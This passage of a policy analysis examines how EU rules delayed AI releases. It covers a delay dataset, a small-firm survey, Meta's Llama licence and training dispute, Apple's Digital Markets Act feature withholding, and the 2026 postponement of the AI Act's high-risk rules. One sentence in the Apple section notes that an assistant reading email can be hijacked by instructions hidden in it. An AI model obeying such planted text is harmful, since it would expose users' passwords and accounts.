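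European institutions waited longer for the restricted model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by September, after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews put the wait at three months in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, offers a favourable interpretation of such restrictions, that developers are giving dangerous capabilities to defenders before attackers obtain them.

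The June order also did political damage. Three days after it, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, writes that the shutdown strengthened Europe's desire for its own AI. If European customers moved to European models, American developers would earn less in Europe and have less reason to follow EU rules, there or at home.

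### What the count leaves out

The causes are the weakest part of the data. Often the only public sources on a late release are the company's own explanation and press reports that repeat it. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame the law rather than admit, for example, that it was short of computing power. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, noted that the press had cited legal problems for almost all of the recent postponements in the EU, and asked whether companies had more strategic reasons. The count of 56 cases may therefore be too high. The rates of 11% and 7% are more reliable because they are based on release dates.

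The four companies are all large and American. The dataset leaves out Microsoft, xAI, Chinese developers and all small firms. It also counts releases of models, not features, so it can miss the delay when a late feature uses a model that arrived on time. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reached the EU nine months after the United States, and then in only eight of 27 member states, according to Kroet's *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*.

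This may explain why companies blame a wider range of laws than the researchers do. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the reasons companies most often give for late products as data protection, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest platforms. The researchers found no strong evidence that the DMA or the AI Act had delayed a model. The DMA governs how a platform connects its own services with other companies' products, so it is more likely to delay a feature inside a phone or a search engine than a model, as in Apple's dispute with the EU.

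The AI Act had little opportunity to cause delays. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, ten months before the data end, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Until then, a developer that was unsure about these rules could launch with very little risk. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

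### A trade group's survey of small firms

ACT, a trade group also known as The App Association, commissioned the polling firm TechnoMetrica to survey small developers. TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports answers collected online in August and September 2025 from 557 owners and senior managers of technology firms with up to 250 employees, 123 of them in Britain.

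Six in ten firms said they got AI tools later than firms elsewhere, but 46% called the delays minor and 14% called them significant. That many firms could experience delays even if nine in ten models arrive on time. A firm that follows eight releases, each with an independent 11% chance of being late, has a 61% chance of encountering at least one delay.

Of the firms that develop AI, 14% said that regulation had significantly delayed development of their own products, and 45% said it had done so somewhat. In ACT's parallel US survey, 44% of small developers reported launch delays because of regulation, although the US has no general AI law. Developers under much lighter rules therefore reported delays at about three quarters of the European rate of 59%.

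Of the developers, 35% said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules, and 60% said they had not. The changes they listed were mostly to data handling and safety checks, and a third of them had added or expanded disclaimers. Adding a disclaimer hardly counts as removing or downgrading a feature, so the 35% probably includes firms that only added a safeguard. TechnoMetrica also did not ask whether developers made the changes for customers outside Europe, which is information needed to study the Brussels effect.

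ACT has an interest in the result. Apple provided more than half of the group's sponsorship revenue in 2020, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*. A month before the Commission proposed postponing part of the AI Act, ACT's president, Morgan Reed, told Jones (2025), "We're hoping Europe can take a pause" (*Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*).

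ACT also made a mistake in one of its headline numbers, an estimate that a one-year delay in access to AI costs a firm $313,000 in lost savings. It multiplied the median firm's yearly operating expenses, $1.75 million, by the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays and two other fractions. It left out how much those firms save, a median of 8.9% in the same survey. Multiplying by that figure as well reduces the estimate to about $28,000.

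However, 61% of the firms expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. More than four in five were at least somewhat confident that they could comply. These firms appear to mind delay and uncertainty more than the rules themselves, which fits the comparison between the EU and Britain.

### The consumer groups' reply

European consumer groups dispute that a late product is a loss. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the umbrella group for consumer associations, told Kroet that if companies cannot guarantee that their AI products respect the law, consumers are not missing out, because the products are not yet safe to release in the EU. Pant thinks companies should adapt their products to the law rather than the reverse. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, said that people who use Facebook do not expect the company to train AI on their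 data.

The argument is strong where a regulator has found a breach, or where its questions lead to a better product. Google explained its data use to users more clearly before Bard reached the EU, and a count of delays includes the weeks Europeans lost but not improvements like this. The argument is weaker where nobody has said what the law requires. If a model is on sale in London but not in Paris, under almost the same legal text, it has not failed a legal test in Paris, and the company may only have been unable to find out whether it would pass.

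Euroconsumers, which represents consumers in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, takes that problem more seriously. It asked authorities and legislators to give AI companies "big and small" clear guidance, so that the rules do not become a barrier. Arnal wants something similar from the European Data Protection Board. Regulators could grant Euroconsumers' request without repealing or postponing anything.

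## Meta's withheld models and delayed assistant in Europe

Meta delayed or withheld about a quarter of its model releases in the EU, the highest rate among the four companies in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. In July 2024 it blamed "unpredictable" European regulation. The dispute behind that complaint began when Meta planned to train its Llama language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe.

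### The training plan and the pause

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, about its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts in March 2024. From 22 May it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form, and it meant to start training on 26 June. Fratta (2024), a Meta privacy executive, wrote in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that the company would use public posts, comments and photos, but not private messages or the accounts of under-18s. Its legal basis would be legitimate interests, so it could use people's posts unless they objected. An objection sent before training began would keep a person's data out of that round and all later ones. The Hamburg data protection authority (2024) advised users who didn't want their data used to object before the start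 date.

On 6 June the campaign group noyb complained to eleven national authorities, including Norway's and Greece's (Harte, 2024, *NOYB lodges 11 EU Complaints About How Personal Data will be Used*). It asked for an urgent ban on using 300 million residents' data without their consent. The GDPR's urgency procedure lets a national authority act on its own territory without waiting for the lead regulator.

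Meta paused the plan eight days later. Fratta said the company was responding to a request the DPC had made on behalf of the other European authorities. The DPC (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta". The DPC issued no formal order, so Meta had nothing to appeal and other developers had no published reasoning to learn from.

Meta also delayed the European launch of Meta AI, the assistant it was adding to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Fratta wrote that without local data, the company could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience".

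### How a licence withholds a model that anyone can download

A month later Meta extended the dispute to its models. It told Axios (*Scoop*, 2024) that it would release a multimodal Llama, which handles images as well as text, "but not in the EU". It would still offer a larger text-only model there.

Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Meta therefore cannot cut off a country as OpenAI did when it blocked access from Italy, but it can refuse permission to use the model. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, granted the rights to use, copy and modify the model, but the acceptable use policy included in it denied those rights for multimodal models to individuals living in the EU and companies based there. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, also blocked downloads of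 these models from the EU, according to *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* by the software developer Durner.

A European hobbyist could find a copy of the model elsewhere, probably without Meta ever knowing, but a company that did the same risked a lawsuit from Meta for using it without a licence. The exclusion therefore mainly affected businesses, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* shows that Meta defined it narrowly.

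| Who wants to use a multimodal Llama model | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| Person living in the EU, for private purposes | No |
| Company with its principal place of business in the EU | No |
| EU subsidiary of an American company, for development or distribution | No |
| EU resident working for a non-EU company, as part of the job | Yes |
| Non-EU company selling a product in the EU | Yes |
| EU customer of a product built on the model | Yes |

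Start-ups based in Paris could not build apps on Llama's vision models for customers anywhere, although American start-ups could sell such apps in Paris.

Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so the clause covered the whole generation. The clause had also appeared in the policy for Llama 3.3, whose single model handles only text, as a user pointed out in the Hugging Face discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*. Meta seems to have carried the wording forward without much thought about what it excluded.

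### The opinion and the partial return

On 17 December 2024 the European Data Protection Board adopted the opinion that the DPC had requested. The Board accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis for training and answered two questions that particularly matter to a company that gives its models away.

The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, its developer must show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. The Board also said that if the training was unlawful, a regulator may order corrections, up to deleting the model, and that another company deploying the model should have checked how the developer trained it. Meta could delete its own copy of a Llama model, but not the copies that others had downloaded.

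The Board did not analyse the GDPR's special rules for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which people often reveal in public posts. The DPC (2025) described the opinion as "general criteria", which do not amount to permission.

Meta resumed its European plans in stages. On 20 March 2025 it began launching Meta AI in 41 European countries, after what it called almost a year of intensive engagement with regulators. This version was at first limited to text chat in six languages and lacked the image generation available to Americans. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. In April it announced that it would go ahead with training on Europeans' public posts, and it started on 27 May, eleven months later than originally planned.

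By then Meta had notified users a second time, made the form easier to use and extended the notice period. It had also added filters to the training data and the model's output, and rewritten its risk assessments. The DPC listed these changes without formally approving the training, and required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

In the weeks before the training started, a consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the higher regional court in Cologne for an injunction against it. On 23 May the court refused, finding after a summary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interests and that its plan did not break the Digital Markets Act. Hamburg's regulator then dropped its own urgency procedure. In August the higher regional court in Schleswig rejected an application by a Dutch foundation, SOMI, because it had waited too long to claim urgency.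 Both courts ruled in interim proceedings, so the training could continue, but they did not settle whether it was lawful.

### Meta's newest models

In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a new model family, Muse. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the first Muse model would improve the Meta AI app and website everywhere they already operated, while new features would start in the United States. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that a paid service for software developers followed in July as a preview available only in the United States. Meta later advertised "expanded global access". The US-only preview also excluded non-EU countries such as Japan and Australia, so it is poor evidence about the effect of EU rules.

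Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is much better evidence. It is a multimodal model with downloadable weights, the kind Meta had refused to license to Europeans, but it is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that excludes no country (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock of OpenUK, a trade body for open technology, called it "markedly different from Llama" in this respect (Saini, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026).

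Meta also launched Muse, an agent that carries out tasks such as drafting emails and booking trips through a user's connected accounts. It opened in the United States on 8 September and in the EU on 7 December, two weeks after its British release (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*).

| Product | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025, text only |
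| Multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | On release | On release | Excluded by licence |
| Muse Glimmer | On release | On release | On release |
| Muse agent | September 2026 | November 2026 | December 2026 |

The gap between the British and EU launches shrank from five months for the assistant to two weeks for the agent, although an agent that reads people's email raises harder privacy questions than a text chatbot. The European Commission confirmed in late November that Meta had announced the launch, but did not approve it, according to Schock's *Meta Muse* (2026). The setting that lets Meta train on eligible conversations is on by default (GeekRadar, *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access*, 2026), so Meta has kept the opt-out approach that noyb attacked in 2024.

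### What was unpredictable

Meta told Axios that its problem was training on European data, not the AI Act. The GDPR had not changed when Meta complained, but the regulators' response had. Meta believed it had addressed their feedback before it announced the plan, and then had to stop. The DPC says it found and reported several problems in Meta's first documents. Both accounts may be true, since a regulator's early comments are not binding, least of all on the other authorities that received noyb's complaints.

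It was undecided whether legitimate interests could cover the use of years of posts that people had published for other reasons. Meta had reason to doubt that they could, because in July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had held that legitimate interests did not allow Facebook to personalise advertising without consent. Meta then had to change its legal basis for advertising again.

Britain's regulator, the ICO, had also asked for a pause, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Meta's British training was still on hold in July, when the company told Axios that it saw less uncertainty in Britain and would launch the multimodal model there, so it was predicting, correctly, how the ICO would behave. Two years later the ICO treated the Muse agent much as it had treated the training plan. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) describes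 talks before the launch and a voluntary scheme for monitoring and reporting, and leaves Meta responsible for complying with the law.

### Legal risk, bargaining or an unfinished product

Legal risk explains the training pause well. Based on Meta's 2023 revenue, the maximum GDPR fine would have been about $5.4 billion, and the DPC had fined the company over its data transfers a year earlier. Meta has also held back products from American states for similar reasons. In October 2024, according to Taylor Wessing, it said it would not test facial recognition to verify users' identities in the EU, Britain, Texas or Illinois. Texas had obtained $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition that July.

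The same explanation doesn't fit the Llama licence well. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which the licence did not exclude. Meta released Llama 4 with the exclusion after the Board's opinion and nine days before announcing that it would train on Europeans' posts. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the AI Act was the motive. That may have played a part in 2025, but in 2024 Meta was still offering Europeans large text models, which the Act treats the same way as multimodal ones. Meta later released Muse Glimmer without an exclusion, eight days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for such models.

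Bargaining explains the licence better. The licence excluded European software companies, which can lobby their governments, but not ordinary consumers. The exclusion cost Meta little, because Llama earned almost nothing from licence fees. Six days before the release of Llama 3.2, Meta and other companies published an open letter asking for quick, clear decisions that would allow the use of European data in AI training. But Meta launched the assistant and resumed training months before the Commission proposed to soften the GDPR, and Muse Glimmer arrived while that proposal was still under negotiation, so if Meta was holding out for looser legislation, it gave up early. Meta could also show its displeasure without withholding products. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and went on operating there. The dates fit a demand for a clear answer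 from regulators, which Meta partly got in December 2024, better than a demand for new law.

Fratta's argument about quality amounted to a claim that the assistant was not ready. Meta weakened that argument in March 2025 by launching with a model not trained on EU users' posts. The assistant already worked in French, German, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese by July 2024, so languages were not the obstacle. It reached Britain, Brazil and the Philippines in October 2024, according to TechRadar's *Meta AI can imagine anything… except operating in the EU*. Product readiness more plausibly explains the later wait for the Muse agent, since Meta launched it in the EU with local shopping and travel partners, and most of the delay affected Britain too.

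### Whether other countries got the objection form

Meta did not offer the objection form to all its users. In September 2024 its global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, told an Australian Senate inquiry that Australians had no such option and that Europeans had one because of Europe's laws. Meta had been using Australians' public posts for training without asking them.

Brazilians did get a form, because their own regulator demanded it. Brazil's data protection law closely follows the GDPR, and in July 2024 the authority that enforces it suspended Meta's training on Brazilians' data. Meta responded by switching off some of its AI features there. The authority lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta promised to notify users and give them a simpler way to object. Brazilians therefore got the form through the de jure Brussels effect, while Australians, whose law required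 nothing similar, did not get one.

The filters on the model's output may also apply outside Europe if Meta built them into a model that it uses in many countries. The DPC did not say whether Meta did this or added the filters only to its European service.

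## Apple's delayed AI features and the Digital Markets Act

Since 2024, Apple has blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), for keeping AI features off European iPhones. These features run inside the phone's operating system, and the DMA governs access to that system.

### Equal access to the phone

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that the European Commission designates for specific services. Apple's designated services are the App Store, Safari, and the iPhone and iPad operating systems, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for repeated breaches. Ten percent of Apple's 2025 revenue would be about $42 billion.

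Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same operating system features that its own products use. If an Apple Watch can show and answer an iPhone's notifications, for example, other makers' watches must be able to do so too. The gatekeeper may add safeguards, but only if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified.

This duty matters more for an assistant than for an ordinary app. To send an email or order food for someone, an assistant has to read personal data and operate other apps, which the iPhone normally doesn't let apps do. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, expects assistants to become the main way people use their phones. If Apple lets Siri operate other apps, Article 6(7) requires it to give competitors such as ChatGPT the same access, provided the user consents.

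Article 6(7) requires Apple to give competitors equal access to a feature only once Apple's own products use it. If Siri cannot operate other apps on European iPhones, competitors have no claim to equal access. Apple can therefore comply by leaving a feature out, which takes no engineering work.

### Two years of late features

On 21 June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back three new features in the EU that year, citing "regulatory uncertainties" caused by the DMA. The features were Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools for writing, images and Siri; iPhone Mirroring, which lets users view and control an iPhone from a Mac; and improved screen sharing. The law itself had not changed, so Apple's complaint was about unclear interpretation.

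Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025) lists the features still missing in the EU in September 2025. It no longer mentions screen sharing, but it adds live translation for AirPods and two Maps features that store a user's location.

| Feature | United States | iPhones in the EU |
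|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | April 2025 |
| iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | Still missing in September 2025 |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Visited Places and Preferred Routes in Maps | September 2025 | Delayed, with no date given |
| Siri AI | September 2026 | Not before 2027, according to Bloomberg |

On 8 June 2026, Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its assistant. *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), published the same day, announced that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU and that Apple had no timeline for releasing it there. Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which other companies' assistants could use the same capabilities as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

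The Commission describes the same proposal as a request for an exemption of more than 18 months. It considers such an exemption illegal and says the head start might have entrenched Apple in a new market. The two accounts are compatible, since Apple wanted to launch first and give competitors equal access later, while the Commission reads Article 6(7) as requiring equal access at launch. Apple has not published the design of its intermediary, so outsiders cannot judge whether the finished version would have complied.

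Apple's Tim Cook and the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen held a "constructive" video call on 30 June, but it did not end the block (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). Apple released the new iPhone software on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU. On 4 October, Bloomberg reported that Europeans would not get the feature before 2027 and might wait much longer (Aymeric, 2026, *Siri AI*).

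### The same assistant on a Mac

Siri AI already works on Macs in the EU, in languages including French. Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe* that Article 6(7) does not apply to the Mac or to Apple's Vision Pro headset because the Commission has not designated their operating systems. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, so neither law can explain why Apple offers the assistant on the Mac but not on the iPhone.

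Apple made the same distinction in 2024, when it offered Apple Intelligence on European Macs months before European iPhones. Translation does not seem to explain the wait, even though Apple Intelligence began in American English and gained French, German, Italian and Spanish around the time it reached European iPhones. Someone in Germany could already use the English version on a Mac in October 2024, but not on an iPhone.

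The Mac comparison is the clearest evidence in any of the AI cases that a particular law made the difference, but it does not show how. Apple may have been unable to open the features safely, or unwilling to share them. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the second view, calling Apple's decision to withhold them "another way of disabling competition" (Fortune, 2024).

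Google faces the same duty as Apple but chose to offer its Gemini assistant on Android phones in Europe. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what access Google must give to rival assistants. In April it proposed measures that would let these assistants send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo. Specification decisions carry no fines, and Android already allowed people to replace its default assistant, so Google could launch first and adapt later.

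In September 2025, Google blamed the DMA for delaying its latest AI features in Europe. It is less clear whether the law led Microsoft to leave out the EU when it introduced its Copilot assistant in Windows in September 2023. Press reports linked the omission to the DMA, but Microsoft's announcement did not give the law as the reason.

### One connector for the world, app stores for the EU

Apple has also changed products to satisfy EU rules, sometimes worldwide and sometimes only in the EU. A 2022 EU directive required new phones to charge through a USB-C port from 28 December 2024. Apple replaced its own connector with USB-C on new iPhones worldwide in September 2023, more than a year early. The DMA required Apple to allow other companies' app stores, and in March 2024 it did so only in the EU. Early in 2026 it made other companies' headphones easier to pair with iPhones, again only in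 the EU.

Manufacturing costs explain part of the difference. Two connectors would have meant two production lines, two sets of accessories and two stocks of spare parts. To limit a software feature by region, Apple only has to check where the user's account and device are. Hardware can still vary by region, and Apple already sold iPhones in the US without the SIM card tray included elsewhere. Apple also had other reasons to switch to USB-C, since it already used it on Macs and most iPads and many customers wanted one cable. The directive probably set the date of a change that Apple might have made anyway. Apple stopped selling older models with the old connector in the EU in December 2024 but kept selling them elsewhere for some weeks.

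Once Apple had written the software that allows other app stores in the EU, offering it in Texas or Brazil would have required little more engineering. But it would have put at risk the commission of up to 30% that Apple takes on sales through its own store. The cost of building a second version therefore cannot explain why Apple allowed these stores only in the EU. Limiting compliance to one region is far more attractive to a firm when the rule would reduce its income wherever it applied.

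This loss can be added to the redesign example from the first section, where a worldwide redesign cost 40 once, a regional version cost 10 a year, and the redesign was cheaper if the yearly chance of repeal was below 25%. If applying the rule abroad also loses the firm 6 a year in income, the redesign saves only 4 a year. It is then cheaper only if the rule lasts more than ten years on average, which means a yearly chance of repeal below 10%. If the loss is more than 10 a year, the regional version is cheaper even if the rule is permanent. Apple's app stores probably belong in this last group, so Apple had reason to limit them to the EU even if it expected the DMA to last.

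Other governments have extended the duty by law. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) notes that Japan and Britain have adopted their own laws on unfair practices by digital platforms. Apple began allowing other companies' app stores in Japan in December 2025, when the Japanese law took effect. So far, this de jure Brussels effect has spread the DMA's requirements further than Apple's own choices have.

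The DMA protects competition, so it is only an analogy for AI safety rules. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour or documenting its training data gives a developer's rivals very little compared with what a gatekeeper gives its rivals by complying with the DMA. Developers should therefore usually lose less income by applying a safety rule worldwide, which makes them more likely to do so than Apple's record suggests.

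Apple argues on safety grounds that competing assistants with deep access to a phone could send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's control, and that attackers can hijack such systems to steal passwords. The danger is real, because an assistant that reads a user's email can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in it. But Siri AI reads the same email, so Apple's argument depends on its own safeguards being better than those it could require of competitors. The DMA allows Apple to require some safeguards.

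### Withholding as bargaining

*Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that critics see Apple's announcement as a deliberate attempt to pressure the EU. Bloomberg's October report, as Aymeric relays it, went further and described Apple as betting that frustrated customers would turn public opinion against the regulator. The argument is that Apple can choose when to remind millions of voters, through each missing feature, that a law has drawbacks.

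In September 2025, when the Commission was consulting on its first review of the DMA, Apple called for the law to be repealed and replaced with a more suitable one. On 24 September, Apple published a list of missing features addressed to users in the EU and predicted that the list would "probably get longer". It also complained that the Commission's interpretation was "constantly changing". Apple has also helped to fund ACT, a trade group that blamed EU rules for delays in its survey of small developers.

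A Commission spokesman replied in 2025 that the Commission had no intention of repealing the DMA. On Siri AI, the Commission replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Euronews, 2026). eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* (2026) reports that the Commission also called EU law non-negotiable.

The review, published on 28 April 2026, concluded that the DMA "remains fit for purpose and does not need to be revised". The European Commission's *DMA Review* explains that gatekeepers had been complying for only about two years, too short a time to justify changing the law. The technology industry rejected this as unbalanced, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC’s ‘unbalanced’ evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026). *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), by the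 digital rights network EDRi, instead argues that lax enforcement and political interference let gatekeepers keep their dominance. The law may become stricter for AI, because the Commission will assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category the DMA already contains.

Apple's behaviour only partly fits the idea of a campaign for repeal. It launched Apple Intelligence in the EU in April 2025, a date it had announced the previous October, without any change to the law. It brought Live Translation to Europeans after about three months, once its engineers had done the additional work. A company holding out for repeal would have withheld both. Apple also risks losing phone sales when it withholds AI features, since they are one of the main reasons it gives customers to buy a new phone.

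Siri AI fits the bargaining explanation better. Six weeks after the review ruled out a revision, Apple withheld its most important new feature without giving a release date. It wanted a specific concession, an 18-month period in which Article 6(7) would not fully apply to Siri AI. That would have postponed the rule for one product, which amounts to a small regulatory reversal. Apple may also believe everything it has written about security. Pressure and a sincere objection would look the same from outside, and both would lead Apple to publicize the reason for the delay as widely as possible.

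The pressure is credible because waiting costs Apple little. Europeans who cannot use Siri AI still buy iPhones, so Apple loses only the extra sales the assistant would bring. A company that sells only a chatbot would lose all its European revenue by withholding it there, which may be one reason OpenAI returned to Italy within a month.

### When the firm helps to create the doubt

The examples in the first section assumed that a firm can predict the chance of repeal but cannot influence it. In the second example, entering a market that earned 50 a year was worth 20 + 10q, and waiting was worth 50q, where q was the probability of repeal. At a 30% chance of repeal, entering is worth 23 and waiting 15, so the firm should enter. But if the firm's absence annoys enough voters to raise that chance to 60%, waiting is worth 30, compared with 23 for entering, and the firm should stay out.

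Apple withheld its AI features partly to create doubt about the rule, so a researcher who later saw an uncertain rule and a missing product would be partly wrong to conclude that the uncertainty kept the product away. This error can be larger when a firm has more influence over the rule. A single power plant could do little about the court that decided whether the sulphur dioxide rule applied in Florida, whereas Apple is one of only seven gatekeepers and negotiates directly with the Commission.

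Good evidence about instability therefore has to come from reversals that the firm did not help to cause, such as a judgment in somebody else's lawsuit or an election result. Apple's case offers a weaker check. The April 2026 review made repeal less likely, so if doubt about the DMA's survival had been keeping features away, Apple should have become more willing to launch them afterwards. Instead it became less willing, which suggests that the delay came from the disagreement over what Article 6(7) requires and Apple's wish to change those requirements, rather than from doubt about the law's survival.

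The pressure has so far had little effect on the law. The Commission has not changed the DMA's text and has refused the 18 months, and Aymeric judges that Apple's gamble is slow to produce results.

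## The EU's 2026 postponement of its high-risk AI rules

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, six days before most of them were due to apply. This is the clearest reversal so far of an AI rule that foreign developers were preparing to follow. By contrast, the EU did not change the DMA while Apple was lobbying against it.

### The duties due in August 2026

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and judging creditworthiness as examples. Or it may be a safety component in a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a surgical robot. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later.

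A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data it was trained on, write technical documentation, let people oversee it and assess whether it complies with the Act. The company must also keep monitoring the system after the sale. The fine for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duties also apply to companies outside the EU if they sell a system there or if people in the EU use its output. An American firm whose software ranks applicants for a job in Munich would have to comply.

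### The missing standards

The Act's requirements are broad. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, so companies need something more precise to test against. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to provide this. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. For nearly all stand-alone uses, the company assesses its own system, so a standard is also its best defence if a regulator later disagrees.

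In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Other parts of the system were late too. Some member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk only in late May 2026, almost four months after the Act's deadline.

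Legislators therefore postponed the rules largely because nobody had explained them in enough detail. This makes it hard to use the case to test the effect of reversal alone. A company that paused its compliance work in 2025 may have been waiting for the standards, a postponement or both, and it would have acted the same way in each case.

### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, explains that the rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and to AI inside products after twelve months. If these never became available, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

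Under this plan, a confirmation on 1 March 2027 would have brought the stand-alone rules into effect on 1 September, giving companies only six months' notice. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for the plan's two latest possible start dates to become fixed dates. Telecoms companies wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were ready, however long that took.

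Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and chose the fixed dates. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the package to late standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected.

Parliament voted on the amendment on 16 June 2026, the Council made its decision on 29 June, and the law was signed on 8 July, according to its text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the adoption to 29 May, which is probably a slip for 29 June. The Official Journal of the European Union published the law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

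The original deadline of 2 August remained law until 27 July. If Parliament and the Council had failed to agree in time, a company that stopped preparing in November 2025 would have had to comply before it was ready. This risk was small after the May deal, but Ogletree (2026), an American employment law firm, still suggested that employers might want to prepare for the original date.

### What legislators moved, softened and added

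| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
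| The same marks, for systems launched from August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for general-purpose models kept their dates. Stand-alone systems gained 16 months and AI inside products gained 12.

Some of the high-risk rules will be easier to meet when they take effect. Companies somewhat above the EU's size limit for small and medium-sized firms may now use the simplified paperwork for smaller ones. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer makes the machine high-risk, unless the software's failure would endanger people. They took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to write matching requirements into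 the machinery law by August 2028.

A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply may keep selling the same type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. This gives foreign developers a reason to enter the EU market before December 2027 instead of waiting to see whether the rules are kept. The exemption is more useful for a medical scanner with a fixed design than for software that is often redesigned.

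Legislators softened the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025 and which companies were already following. Companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they need only take measures to support staff in learning, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge.

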